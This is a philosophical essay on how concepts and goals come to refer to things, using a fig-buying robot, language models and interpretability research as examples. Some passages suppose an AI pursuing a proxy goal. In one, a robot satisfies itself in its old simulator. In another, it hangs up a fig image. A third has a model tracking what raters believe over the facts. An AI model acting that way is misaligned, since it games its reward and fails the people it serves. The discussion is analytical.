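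A commenter on the dialogue suggests that the concept of Santa Claus refers to a cultural tradition. This explains how a person can be wrong about Santa. Someone who believed that he was green and furry and hated fun would make bad predictions about what other people say, so the concept does carry information about something. But a child who stays awake listening for Santa is expecting a person, so the tradition isn't what the child has in mind.

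### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem, which he first published in 1987, starts from the thought that plastic figs trigger F only because figs do. They work by passing for figs. If figs lost the power to trigger F, plastic figs would lose it too. The reverse isn't true, because a robot that learned to spot the seam on a plastic fig would stop responding to plastic figs and go on responding to real ones. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. F refers to figs if:

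1. it is a law that figs cause F to fire;
2. anything else that causes F to fire does so only because figs do, and not the reverse;
3. this dependence holds at a given moment, and isn't just a fact about how the robot learned.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The theory also handles questions sensibly. If the owner asks what was in last night's tart, F may fire with no fruit in sight, but only because F is already connected to figs.

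The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could trigger a brain state whether or not anything else did. The electrode's effect wouldn't depend on figs, so the second condition would fail for nearly every concept. The problem is even clearer for an artificial network, because an engineer can write a value directly into memory. Petersen alludes to an experiment of this kind that made a language model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

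The distance problem also returns. If figs turned bright green tomorrow, they would stop triggering F, but the old purple images would still trigger it. Figs can trigger F only through an image. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, but the image's connection to F is the fundamental one. If there are many such images, F could stop responding to one and still respond to the rest, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend. In that case the theory assigns F no referent.

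The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. When no test could separate them, anyone who stopped responding to one would have stopped responding to the other, so each response depended on the other. The robot's response to plastic figs counted as a mistake only because the figs had a seam that the robot could learn to see. If the robot responded to a perfect wax fig, the theory could not count that as a mistake.

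The most basic objection is that the theory may be circular. F's firing is an electrical event that could have all sorts of causes, so we need to explain why plastic figs can produce it only because figs can. The obvious explanation is that the robot mistakes plastic figs for figs, but this assumes that F already means "fig". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory is generally accepted as a solution, and attempts to pick out the right causes repeatedly risk relying on meaning implicitly.

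### Reference outside the head

These difficulties concern which causes count. A separate argument supports the more general idea that reference depends on things outside the thinker. In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes the same as H2O. Before chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had internally identical thoughts and sensations. Yet Putnam held that the first person's word "water" referred to H2O and the double's to XYZ. Externalism is the view that content partly depends on a thinker's surroundings.

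The same could happen to two copies of the fig robot. One works in a town where the purple fruit at the market is figs, and the other in a town where it is an unrelated fruit that looks and tastes the same. Their memories might match number for number, but on Putnam's view F refers to figs in the first robot and to the lookalikes in the second. If someone shipped a crate of the lookalikes to the first town, the first robot would be wrong to take them for figs. Either fruit would trigger F in either robot, but the robots differ in which fruit actually has triggered it, so nobody could discover the difference by inspecting their networks.

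Saul Kripke's account of names, in lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), relies on history in a similar way. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, divide it into three parts. An initial event, such as a baptism, attaches the name to a person. Speakers then pass the name along a chain, and someone at the end of the chain uses it, perhaps knowing almost nothing about the person named. Kripke's example is a speaker who has heard of Richard Feynman, can't say what sets him apart from other famous physicists, and still refers to Feynman. But each person who receives the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Somebody who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

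If people can borrow a referent this way, perhaps machines can too. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that a language model's training text has a history that runs back to the things its writers were discussing, and that this history may be enough to make the model's words refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that the right history isn't enough, because Kripke also required an intention to defer to other speakers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* adds that the history explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but doesn't fully explain what reference is.

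If Mandelkern and Linzen are completely right, the word "fig" refers to the fruit when the robot uses it. That would do little to help the robot's owner get real figs, because what the robot brings home depends on F. If the owner's order activates F, and F responds just as well to plastic figs, the robot can use the English word correctly and still bring back plastic ones.

### An agent that has known only a simulation

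Putnam's later thought experiment concerns a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, with a computer feeding signals to its nerves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains that his argument needs the premise that a word can refer to a thing only if the two are causally linked in the right way. The brain has never had the right link to trees or vats, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. If it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is therefore not true, and Putnam concluded that the sceptic's worry that we might be such brains defeats itself. A critical paper, *Brains in a Vat*, objects that Putnam's account, together with his other assumptions, would imply that people can't know what they mean or think.

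That dispute is about what a thinker can know from the inside. Engineers observe their systems from the outside and know which ones were trained in a simulator. Suppose they train the fig robot's network entirely in a simulated kitchen and then install it in a real one. Throughout training, F fired because of a data structure that the simulator drew as a purple fruit. What does F refer to when the robot starts work in the real kitchen?

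On a strict reading of Putnam's premise, F refers to simulated figs, so the robot is mistaken whenever it applies F to a real fig. If later causes count equally, F gradually comes to mean "simulated fig or real fig", which is the disjunction problem again. On a more generous reading, F is indirectly connected to real figs through the artist who made the simulated ones and had real ones to copy, much as a reader today is indirectly connected to Shakespeare. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarises the standard view that people can refer to Shakespeare because their community's use of the name has a suitable causal relation to the poet. Putnam's brain in a vat has no such link, because he supposes that the vat and its machinery came about by chance.

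The generous reading seems most natural for a robot that takes orders in English, but it depends on the same kind of borrowed reference that critics say language models lack. The difference could matter in practice. A robot that wants simulated figs and one that wants real figs might shop the same way for years. But if the first gained access to its old simulator, it could fill the simulated cupboard and consider the errand done.

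### What makes a credit score mean "high risk"

Cappelen and Dever try to adapt Kripke's account to neural networks. In their example, an invented system called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks why the number means anything about her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers of 128 artificial neurons with about 150,000 connections, which doesn't help. They think this is the wrong place to look, like searching the molecules of a dollar bill for what makes it valuable.

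They look instead at how the bank trained the network. Programmers took records of past borrowers, labelled each one "high risk" or "low risk", and repeatedly adjusted the network so that its outputs matched the labels. On their account, this process plays the role of Kripke's baptism and makes the output refer to the property of being high risk, without requiring SmartCredit to point at or intend anything.

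What a network's output refers to then depends heavily on the details of training. Suppose a programmer mislabels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The output might refer to "high risk" or to "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If the programmer invents extra borrowers to enlarge the data, there is no fact about whether they would have repaid, so their labels record only what the programmer thinks.

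Even the formula for scoring errors could affect what a network's output refers to. Suppose a borrower is high risk, but SmartCredit lowers its estimate of the probability of this from 0.01 to 0.001. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, the penalty rises from 1.960 to 1.996, less than 2 per cent. Under log loss, which uses the logarithm of the probability, it rises from 2 to 3, or 50 per cent. Training with log loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid extreme errors. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if bitcoin speculators are especially difficult to judge, one formula could anchor the output to "high risk" and the other to "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a bitcoin speculator".

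They propose choosing whichever of these readings gives the system's users the most knowledge. The meaning of SmartCredit's output can then depend on how common speculators are and whether the bank lends to them. They also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training until it often disagrees with its original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer, found a medically better category, or drifted into a useless one. They find it plausible that many questions about what such a system's outputs mean have no answer until people settle on one.

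People's purposes can reasonably help settle what a credit score means, because people read the score and act on it. This is harder to accept for a goal. If the robot's owner decided that F meant "fig", the robot would still buy whatever F responded to. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that more work is needed on internal states that never appear as outputs, and F may be one of these.

### Labelling the states inside a network

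Interpretability researchers try to read such internal states, often by looking for an activation vector, a pattern of activity in a network, that appears when and only when some subject is present. Petersen and Wentworth argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that this repeats the early causal theorists' mistake. Suppose that a network has a vector for horses, and that a cow at night sometimes sets it off by mistake. A researcher who relies on correlation will find that the vector responds to horses and to some cows, and may wrongly conclude that it mixes two concepts. Correlation alone can't distinguish an error from a mixed concept, so Petersen and Wentworth suggest asking what training optimised the vector to detect.

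The error may also come from the researcher's instrument. One commenter mentions sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features. A sparse autoencoder might find a "cat" feature that responds to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector does not, or later parts of the network might correct the error. An odd response is therefore not yet evidence that the network has misrepresented anything.

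Another commenter doubts that the distinction matters for safety, and argues that researchers want to know what a network will do, and a network that treats some cows as horses will do so whatever they call the vector. This is right as long as the network never discovers its error. Suppose the robot brings home plastic figs and then squeezes one. If its goal is about figs, it has failed and has a reason to go back to the store, but if its goal is about figs or plastic figs, it has finished. Both labels fit everything the robot has done so far, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do once it learns more.

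A further comment turns this into a test. A horse concept that fires at a cow is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the concept may simply mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was wrong. A robot has likewise mistaken a plastic fig for a real one if it expects the fig to give when squeezed. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the robot's training history or its trainer's intentions, and the test gives a good answer to the disjunction problem wherever the robot makes definite predictions.

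It helps less with the distance problem, because the predictions are about further observations. A fake fig that looked, felt and tasted right under every test would never make a prediction fail. One commenter accepts something close to this and tentatively suggests having no beliefs directly about the real world, only beliefs about how past and present observations bear on future ones. A person might manage with such beliefs, but a robot whose goals worked the same way would try to bring about observations of figs, and a sufficiently good fake would satisfy those goals.

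## Reference through function: what a concept was selected to track

Petersen and Wentworth advised researchers to ask what training had optimised a network's state to detect. Their advice comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Causal theories had trouble explaining how a concept could be wrong. Teleosemantics has an initial advantage here because a thing can fail to perform its function.

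### From hearts to concepts

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, but only pumping is its function, and the usual explanation for this is historical. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The noise did not help. Philosophers call this the etiological theory of functions, and most teleosemantic theories rely on it.

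A thing keeps its function even when it can't perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, because past glands were selected for doing so. Function in this sense is a historical fact and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

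The same reasoning applies to internal states. If selection kept a state because it tracked figs, then tracking figs is its function. When it fires for a plastic fig, it malfunctions, and the malfunction is a misrepresentation.

The robot's fig concept, F, fired for 95 real figs and 3 plastic ones. Suppose the robot put all 98 in the fruit bowl during training, and its owner gave it a point for each real fig and took one away for each plastic one. F earned 95 − 3 = 92 points. The real figs explain why training kept F, and the plastic ones counted against it, so F means "fig" and the three plastic cases were errors. This deals with the disjunction problem without appealing to good lighting. But if the owner hadn't noticed the plastic figs and had given a point for every item, F would have earned 98 points, and the plastic figs would have helped explain why training kept it. So F's meaning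 depends on which differences affected the selection.

A state can also have a function that it rarely performs. Suppose a small animal loses 1 unit of energy by dashing to its burrow, and the equivalent of 1,000 units by staying put when there is a hawk. Dashing is the better choice whenever the chance of a hawk is above one in a thousand. Selection could then favour an alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100, because the one correct alarm saves far more than the 99 false ones waste. The alarm still means "predator", even though shadows usually trigger it.

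Most teleosemantic theories allow selection through learning, as well as evolution, to give a state its function. They can therefore cover concepts that nobody inherits, such as the concept of a fig. Dretske had earlier defined content by information alone, but in 1986 he argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

Dretske also saw that this leaves the distance problem in place. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If a bar magnet is held above the water, it draws them up and they die. Selection favoured the bacteria's magnets for indicating the mud *by* indicating north, and they still indicate the local direction of north correctly next to the bar magnet, so the natural claim that they misled the bacteria about where the safe mud is is open to doubt.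 Dretske's solution was to require a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A robot that recognises figs by sight, and later by smell and by the label on the crate, has no fixed list of signals for F to refer to, and the figs are what the signals have in common. This solution is still controversial.

### Fly, food or dark speck?

The most famous test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. It usually catches a fly. The signal from eye to tongue could represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing.

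Fodor argued that the signal's function can't determine whether it refers to flies or to small, dark, moving things. If the flies around the pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. Even where the two differ, selection favoured the whole chain of effects: the detector responded to specks, the specks turned out to be food, and the food kept the frog alive.

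Ruth Millikan's answer starts with the user of the signal, the system that moves the tongue. That system's job is to feed the frog, and it has done this only when there was food where the signal indicated, so the signal means that there is frog food there. Karen Neander's answer starts with the producer of the signal, the visual system. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things and could not have favoured it for responding to nutritional value, because a frog's eye has never been able to detect that. So the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there.

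| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: "food" | Neander: "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet that someone flicks past it | Wrong | Correct |
| Its own leg, after brain damage | Wrong | Wrong |

Both theories can deal with the distance problem. On Millikan's view, the frog's signal isn't about light on the retina, because that light has never provided frogs with food. Neander points out that the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way around.

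Each theory has difficulties. An infected fly doesn't do a frog any good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the frog's signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows. This is plausible, but it relies on what the signal's producer can detect, which is Neander's starting point. Neander's theory covers only perception. The robot also has to be able to think about whether there will be figs tomorrow, and events that haven't happened yet can't cause that thought.

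Perhaps the two theories describe different states. The robot has an early stage of processing that responds to purple, pear-shaped things, so it makes no error in responding to a wax fig. The robot's shopping and cooking routines use another state, F, and have succeeded because of fruit, so F is wrong when a wax fig triggers it. Some philosophers, including Dennett, accept that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate. That seems reasonable for frogs, but if a robot buys wax figs, its owner will want to know which of its states went wrong.

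Millikan's later work gives a further reason why a concept might settle on figs. It holds that a mind has mechanisms for recognising the same thing again in different ways. As Bar-On reports in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts Summary Notes*, a thought refers to the thing that its mechanism has the job of tracking, and no single way of recognising that thing is essential. The mechanism is useful because the world is clumpy, meaning that things come in groups whose members share many properties for a reason. Figs are such a group, so whatever the robot learns from one fig, such as how quickly it goes soft, will probably hold for the next. A plastic fig shares only the appearance of a real one. If the robot filed real and plastic figs together, it would learn less about either, so learning puts some pressure on F to track the fruit, even when the owner is careless with points.

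### Why the map is about the territory

The robot keeps a record of what is in the cupboard. Mutual information is symmetric, so the record and the cupboard carry the same amount of information about each other. Why, then, is the record about the cupboard and not the other way round?

In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski argues that the robot's record is about the cupboard because something has optimised the record to fit the cupboard. If the two disagree, the robot changes the record. Demski defines the meaning of a symbol as what the symbol "has been optimized to accurately reflect". This definition is meant to explain meaning without relying on someone to interpret the symbol, because the interpreter's own beliefs would also have to get their meaning from somewhere.

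This account also allows a map to refer to a place that it gets almost entirely wrong. Demski imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London and has detailed beliefs about the surrounding streets. Those beliefs match nothing nearby, but they are still about the person's surroundings, because the person was trying to get the surroundings right.

Demski's definition suits beliefs, but goals need a different rule. The robot changes the world to match its goal, as the shopper does with the list, yet nobody would say that this makes the cupboard about the goal.

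Words are complicated too, because more than one process may be optimising them. In Demski's example, someone says "wire" when they mean a hose. The speaker means a hose because they are using the word to match hoses, but the word itself doesn't mean "hose", because a whole community works to keep it matched to wires. Similarly, a liar doesn't choose "the sun is green today" for its accuracy, but the sentence keeps its meaning because the community maintains the meanings of its words.

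Demski regards teleosemantics as the same idea as "reference maintenance", the work that keeps a signal tied to something distant. For example, when a laptop's battery reading shows 84%, the narrowest interpretation is that certain pixels are lit. The reading also means that a program received the number 84, that a chip in the battery calculated 84 from recent measurements of current, and that the battery is about 84 per cent full. It is much more likely to be wrong about the charge than about the pixels, because the sensor can drift and the battery ages. Engineers therefore added recalibration and error correction. These make sense only if the reading is supposed to be about the charge, because a report of which pixels are lit wouldn't need correcting for an ageing battery.

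We can also learn something about what F refers to from which disturbances the robot corrects for. If it adjusts for the yellow light of the kitchen lamp, it is tracking something more stable than a camera image, perhaps the colour of a surface. If it also squeezes a fig it is unsure about, and changes how it identifies figs by sight when that one turns out to be wax, it is tracking something closer to the fruit. As with the test of F's predictions, an engineer can observe these corrections without knowing the robot's history.

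### Swampman

The reliance on history leads to the best-known objection to teleosemantics. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp come together by pure accident into a perfect physical copy of himself. Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Selection had no part in producing Swampman's brain, so on an etiological theory its parts have no functions, and Swampman has no beliefs or desires about anything. Many people find this very hard to accept.

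Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman could not have thoughts. They say it is natural but mistaken to think he could, just as it was natural but mistaken in 1700 to think there could be water that wasn't H2O. They add that anything so intricate in real life is a product of selection, so our habits mislead us about a case where it isn't.

David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, which contains no swampmen, so the theory can be true even if Swampman would have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that teleosemantics was supposed to say what having a thought consists in. If a thought could exist without a history of selection, it is hard to see how having a thought could consist in having that history.

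In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski treats the Swampman problem as a choice between two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if a past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming it serves a purpose, as we predict a grandmaster's moves by assuming they want to win. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense.

If meaning depends on history, Swampman's first thoughts refer to nothing, though Demski suggests that his brain would start improving his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so they would soon acquire a history of their own. If meaning depends on structure instead, accidents can have meaning. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has at some moment spelled out "1+1=2", and on this view it meant something. Demski is mostly willing to accept that Swampman's first thoughts refer to nothing, because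 a miracle like Swampman doesn't matter for AI safety, but he draws no firm conclusion.

A commenter on Demski's post tries to avoid both problems by requiring the right working parts instead of the right history. Swampman has eyes that send signals to muscles, whereas the gas contains nothing that produces or uses signals. But the commenter admits that several possible users might make equally good sense of the same signal, and that history was what picked out one of them.

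There is a version for AI systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine "Swamp LLM", a language model that nobody has trained, whose random starting values happen to be identical to those of a trained one. They conclude that its states refer to nothing, although even a little further training would start to change that. The two models would give the same answer to every question. Anyone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour can therefore ignore the difference, and for them the training history is useful mainly as evidence of what the network now does. (A copied model isn't a swamp model, since the copying explains why it has those values.)

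### Figs, or the word "fig"?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in a huge body of text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts its internal numerical values to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model further, often using people's ratings of its answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that training by gradient descent counts as selection. Parameter values that reduce error survive, much as traits that improve fitness do. The main difference is that biological mutations are random, while gradient descent moves each value in a direction that lowers the error. They see no reason why this difference should matter, since either process makes clear what a state is for and when it has failed.

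Pre-training rewards a model only for producing correct text. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, if such a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between pieces of text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) uses teleosemantics to reach a similar conclusion, that after pre-training a model's internal states represent co-occurrence statistics, such as how often "fig" appears near "ripe". Fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, which the model encounters through the text and through people's ratings of its answers.

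Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about figs, and all the raters share the same false beliefs about 50 of them. The model earns 950 marks if its states track the facts and 1,000 if they track what the raters believe. Selection would favour tracking the raters' beliefs, just as it favoured "fig or plastic fig" when the owner gave points for plastic. But if each rater made random mistakes instead of sharing the same ones, the model could not predict them and would do best by tracking the facts.

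Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the opposite view. They say a state must meet two conditions to refer to something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and selection must have favoured it for carrying that information. Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

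For the second condition they rely mainly on fine-tuning. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and training then makes such answers more likely. Success then depends on the facts as well as on how people write, so the states that survive training have the function of tracking the world. The example assumes that the judges can tell which answer is more truthful. When they can, this argument and the one in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* predict the same behaviour, because the judges' beliefs match the facts. The predictions differ when the judges are wrong, and in those cases the scores depend on what the judges believe.

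Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaning, when the models were already impressive without that procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. A very capable system might have no states that refer to things, even though a simple animal can have them.

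They are more tentative about pre-training. The immediate function of a model's states is to predict text, but some states might do this by tracking what the text describes. The best evidence comes from board games, where networks trained only on lists of moves have developed internal states that match the board. Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word, and that the sceptic's reasoning would also cast doubt on whether human thought represents the world. Presumably their point is that people can think about objects such as figs even though natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction.

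The frog's case is similar, with the speck corresponding to text and the food to fruit. The comparison doesn't entirely favour the optimists, though. Pellets have never fed a frog, so selection could distinguish food from things that look like it. Pre-training, however, rewards predicting the text, even when the text is false. If most books said that figs grow underground, a model would do better by predicting that they do. In a board game, every list of moves comes from a real sequence of positions, so the text can't misdescribe the board in this way. This may be why the argument works best for board games.

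### What a robot's body adds

The fig robot has a camera and a gripper, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these don't automatically help its language model refer to figs. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that other software carries out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model. If the fig robot works like this, bringing home wax figs a hundred times won't change the state that its language model uses for "fig", so that state will still refer to whatever it referred to before the model was connected to the robot.

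Systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA are different, because their developers train the network itself to turn images and instructions into successful movements. Training can then favour states that carry information about the fruit the robot is trying to pick up. In a 2026 blog post revisiting *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière count such systems among the most interesting recent cases and give Google's Gemini Robotics as an example.

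They also raise the possibility that a network tracks features that matter for prediction, reward or control but don't match human concepts, which would make things harder for the robot's owner. F could then refer to a definite category that includes most figs and a few dates, but that no one has a word for. One reader of the post objects that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human decides what counts as success. The teleosemanticist can accept this, since people also decide which dogs to breed, and it doesn't follow that a dog's thoughts are about its breeder.

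### Leaving out the training history

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system's functions depend on how people use it, not on how it was trained. AI systems are artefacts, and artefacts usually have the functions that people give them. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its "deployment function", even if its developers trained it only to predict text. The function of a part of the system is whatever that part does to contribute to that use.

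A part can have a function that nobody understands. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. Forming the structures is how the minerals contribute to that, so it is their function.

The proposal still allows for error, since a part that usually contributes by carrying information about figs can fail to carry it. It also suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to explain how a model does, or fails to do, what people now use it for. And it would give Swamp LLM some meaningful states as soon as somebody used it.

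Suppose training gave points for anything that looked like a fig, and the owner then uses the robot to buy fruit. On this account, F misrepresents a wax fig as a fig, whereas on an etiological account F is doing what training kept it for. The first description identifies what the owner can complain about. The second is a better guide to what the robot will do next, because it gives no reason to expect the robot to correct itself when it finds out that the fig is wax. Oddly, the first description changes if the owner rents the robot to a shop that wants wax figs for its window, although nothing in the robot has changed.

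### What selection makes a goal about

Papineau's version of teleosemantics starts with desires, so it provides the rule for goals that Demski's definition lacked. The content of a desire is the effect it was selected for. A desire is for food because past desires of that kind led to eating, and evolution or learning kept them for that reason. Papineau then explains beliefs in terms of desires. If you want food and go to the fridge, the content of the belief you act on is that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which going there will satisfy the desire.

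Suppose the robot learns from rewards. It puts figs in a bowl, a camera above the bowl records them, a program turns the image into a reward of 1, and the training algorithm makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did. Did training give the robot a goal about figs, about images of figs, or about reward?

Training favoured the robot's behaviour for all three effects: the arm movement, the figs in the bowl and the reward. Critics had already raised the same problem about people, whose desire for food leads to chewing, then to nutrients, and finally to biological fitness. Papineau replies that only the most immediate effect counts, at the level where the desire is a single unanalysed part of the system. That would rule out fitness. For the robot, his reply seems to favour figs in the bowl over the later reward, but it might equally favour the earlier arm movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia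 of Philosophy calls it controversial whether the reply fully works.

It helps a little to look at cases where real figs and reward don't occur together. Suppose training includes 200 errands. In 190, the bowl held figs and the robot got its reward. In 6, it held wax figs and the robot still got its reward. In 4, it held real figs but a milk carton blocked the camera, so there was no reward. The algorithm strengthened the robot's behaviour after the 196 errands that produced an image of figs and a reward, but not after the 4 where the figs were hidden. Real figs affected the algorithm's updates only because they usually led to the reward.

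The designer was also selecting, however, by choosing the camera and the reward program because they mostly detect figs. The designer would have replaced them after discovering the wax. Seen this way, the reward was a means of selecting for figs, much as Neander's frog responds to light as a means of responding to objects. So the two selection processes had different targets, as they did with "wire" and the hose. With a public word, the community's process can determine the meaning because other speakers correct mistakes. Nobody corrects the robot's goal unless the designer notices the wax, and until then the robot acts on whatever goal the algorithm has produced.

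Paul Pietroski's 1992 story about the kimu shows why an appeal to selection may not satisfy the designer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red. They enjoy seeing it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends the kimu uphill represents a place without snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimu just want to see red. He says that if a red flag were planted among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

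Millikan stands by the verdict, and there may be good theoretical reasons to do so. But Pietroski's description would be more useful to anyone who had to look after some kimu. The same holds for a robot that training has led to seek fig-like images. Even if its goal is about figs according to the right theory, because the designer was selecting for figs, the robot may still hang up the picture when the market is closed. The designer can learn from the history of selection which goals training could have distinguished. To learn which goal the robot ended up with, the designer has to look inside the network or test the robot in cases where figs, images and rewards no longer occur together.

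Selection history also explains little about entirely new goals. Critics of Papineau point out that someone can want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, although no such desire has ever been selected for anything. Papineau can reply that concepts get their content from the old desires and beliefs that contain them, and that people then combine those concepts in new ways. The same reply would apply to an order to bring figs from a shop that opened yesterday. No training run rewarded that exact errand, so what would satisfy the robot's new goal depends on what F already refers to and on how the robot combines F with its other concepts.

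## Reference through structure, and Putnam's objection

The robot's fig concept, F, is connected to its concepts of fruit, cupboards, ripeness and the store. Causal theories and teleosemantics try to explain what F refers to by how F relates to figs. A structural theory starts with the whole network of concepts. On this view, a model represents part of the world when the relations among the model's elements mirror the relations among the things in that part, and each element refers to the thing in the corresponding position.

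A street map works this way. The mark for the station looks nothing like a station, but it lies between the marks for the river and the market, just as the station lies between the river and the market. (Similarity of structure runs both ways, as resemblance does, so the theory still needs something like Demski's account to explain why the map is about the town and not the reverse.)

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model's vectors must be arranged in the same way as some other system's, but its vector for "dog" need not share any properties with dogs. Researchers have used such matches to build bilingual dictionaries without any sample translations, and Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words.

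Suppose that in an English model the vectors for "fig" and "cup" are 2 units apart, those for "fig" and "stone" are 3 apart, and those for "cup" and "stone" are 4 apart. Suppose also that three unlabelled vectors in a German model have the same distances between them. There are six ways to pair the English vectors with the German ones, but only one preserves every distance, and it pairs "fig" with "Feige". If all the distances were 3, all six pairings would fit equally well.

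This connects the English vector to a German one, but not yet to any fruit. Søgaard calls a match with another representation "weak" referential semantics. The strong kind relates words to the world itself. Søgaard also thinks structure is only part of the explanation. It seems to work for colour words, while proper names depend more on chains of speakers.

### Newman's objection

The strong kind is harder to get from structure, because somebody has to say which relations among real things the model should match. The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. Newman argued that any collection with enough things in it has whatever structure you like.

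Suppose the robot's model contains three nodes, with an arrow from the first to the second and another from the second to the third. In logic, a relation is any set of ordered pairs, so the pairs (fig, stone) and (stone, cup) make up a relation among a fig, a stone and a cup. Under this relation, the three objects have the same structure as the model. Any three planets also have that structure, under a relation built the same way. So if we learn that some part of the world has this structure, we learn only that it contains three things.

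The problem didn't arise for the two languages because the relation was distance in both. A structural theory of reference can similarly specify which relations count, such as "left of" or "causes", and structure then narrows down the candidates. But the theory also has to explain why an arrow in the robot's memory stands for "left of" and not for one of the other 511 relations, which is another question about reference.

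### A fig, a stone and a cup

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument starts with a correct interpretation of our words, then reassigns what they refer to. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, imagines an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" to cats, with every other word adjusted to compensate. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, explains the argument by imagining every object in the world laid out with its label. If we shuffle the objects and leave the labels where they are, the same sentences come out true as before.

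The argument can be illustrated with a world that contains only a fig, a stone and a cup, any of which may be in the basket. The basket comes in only through the predicate "is in the basket". On the permuted reading, "the fig" refers to the stone, "the stone" to the cup, and "the cup" to the fig. The predicate changes to match, so it applies to the stone when the fig is in the basket, to the cup when the stone is in the basket, and to the fig when the cup is in the basket.

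| What is in the basket | What "is in the basket" applies to on the permuted reading | "The fig is in the basket", ordinary reading | The same sentence, permuted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | False | False |
| Fig | Stone | True | True |
| Stone | Cup | False | False |
| Cup | Fig | False | False |
| Fig and stone | Stone and cup | True | True |
| Fig and cup | Stone and fig | True | True |
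| Stone and cup | Cup and fig | False | False |
| All three | All three | True | True |

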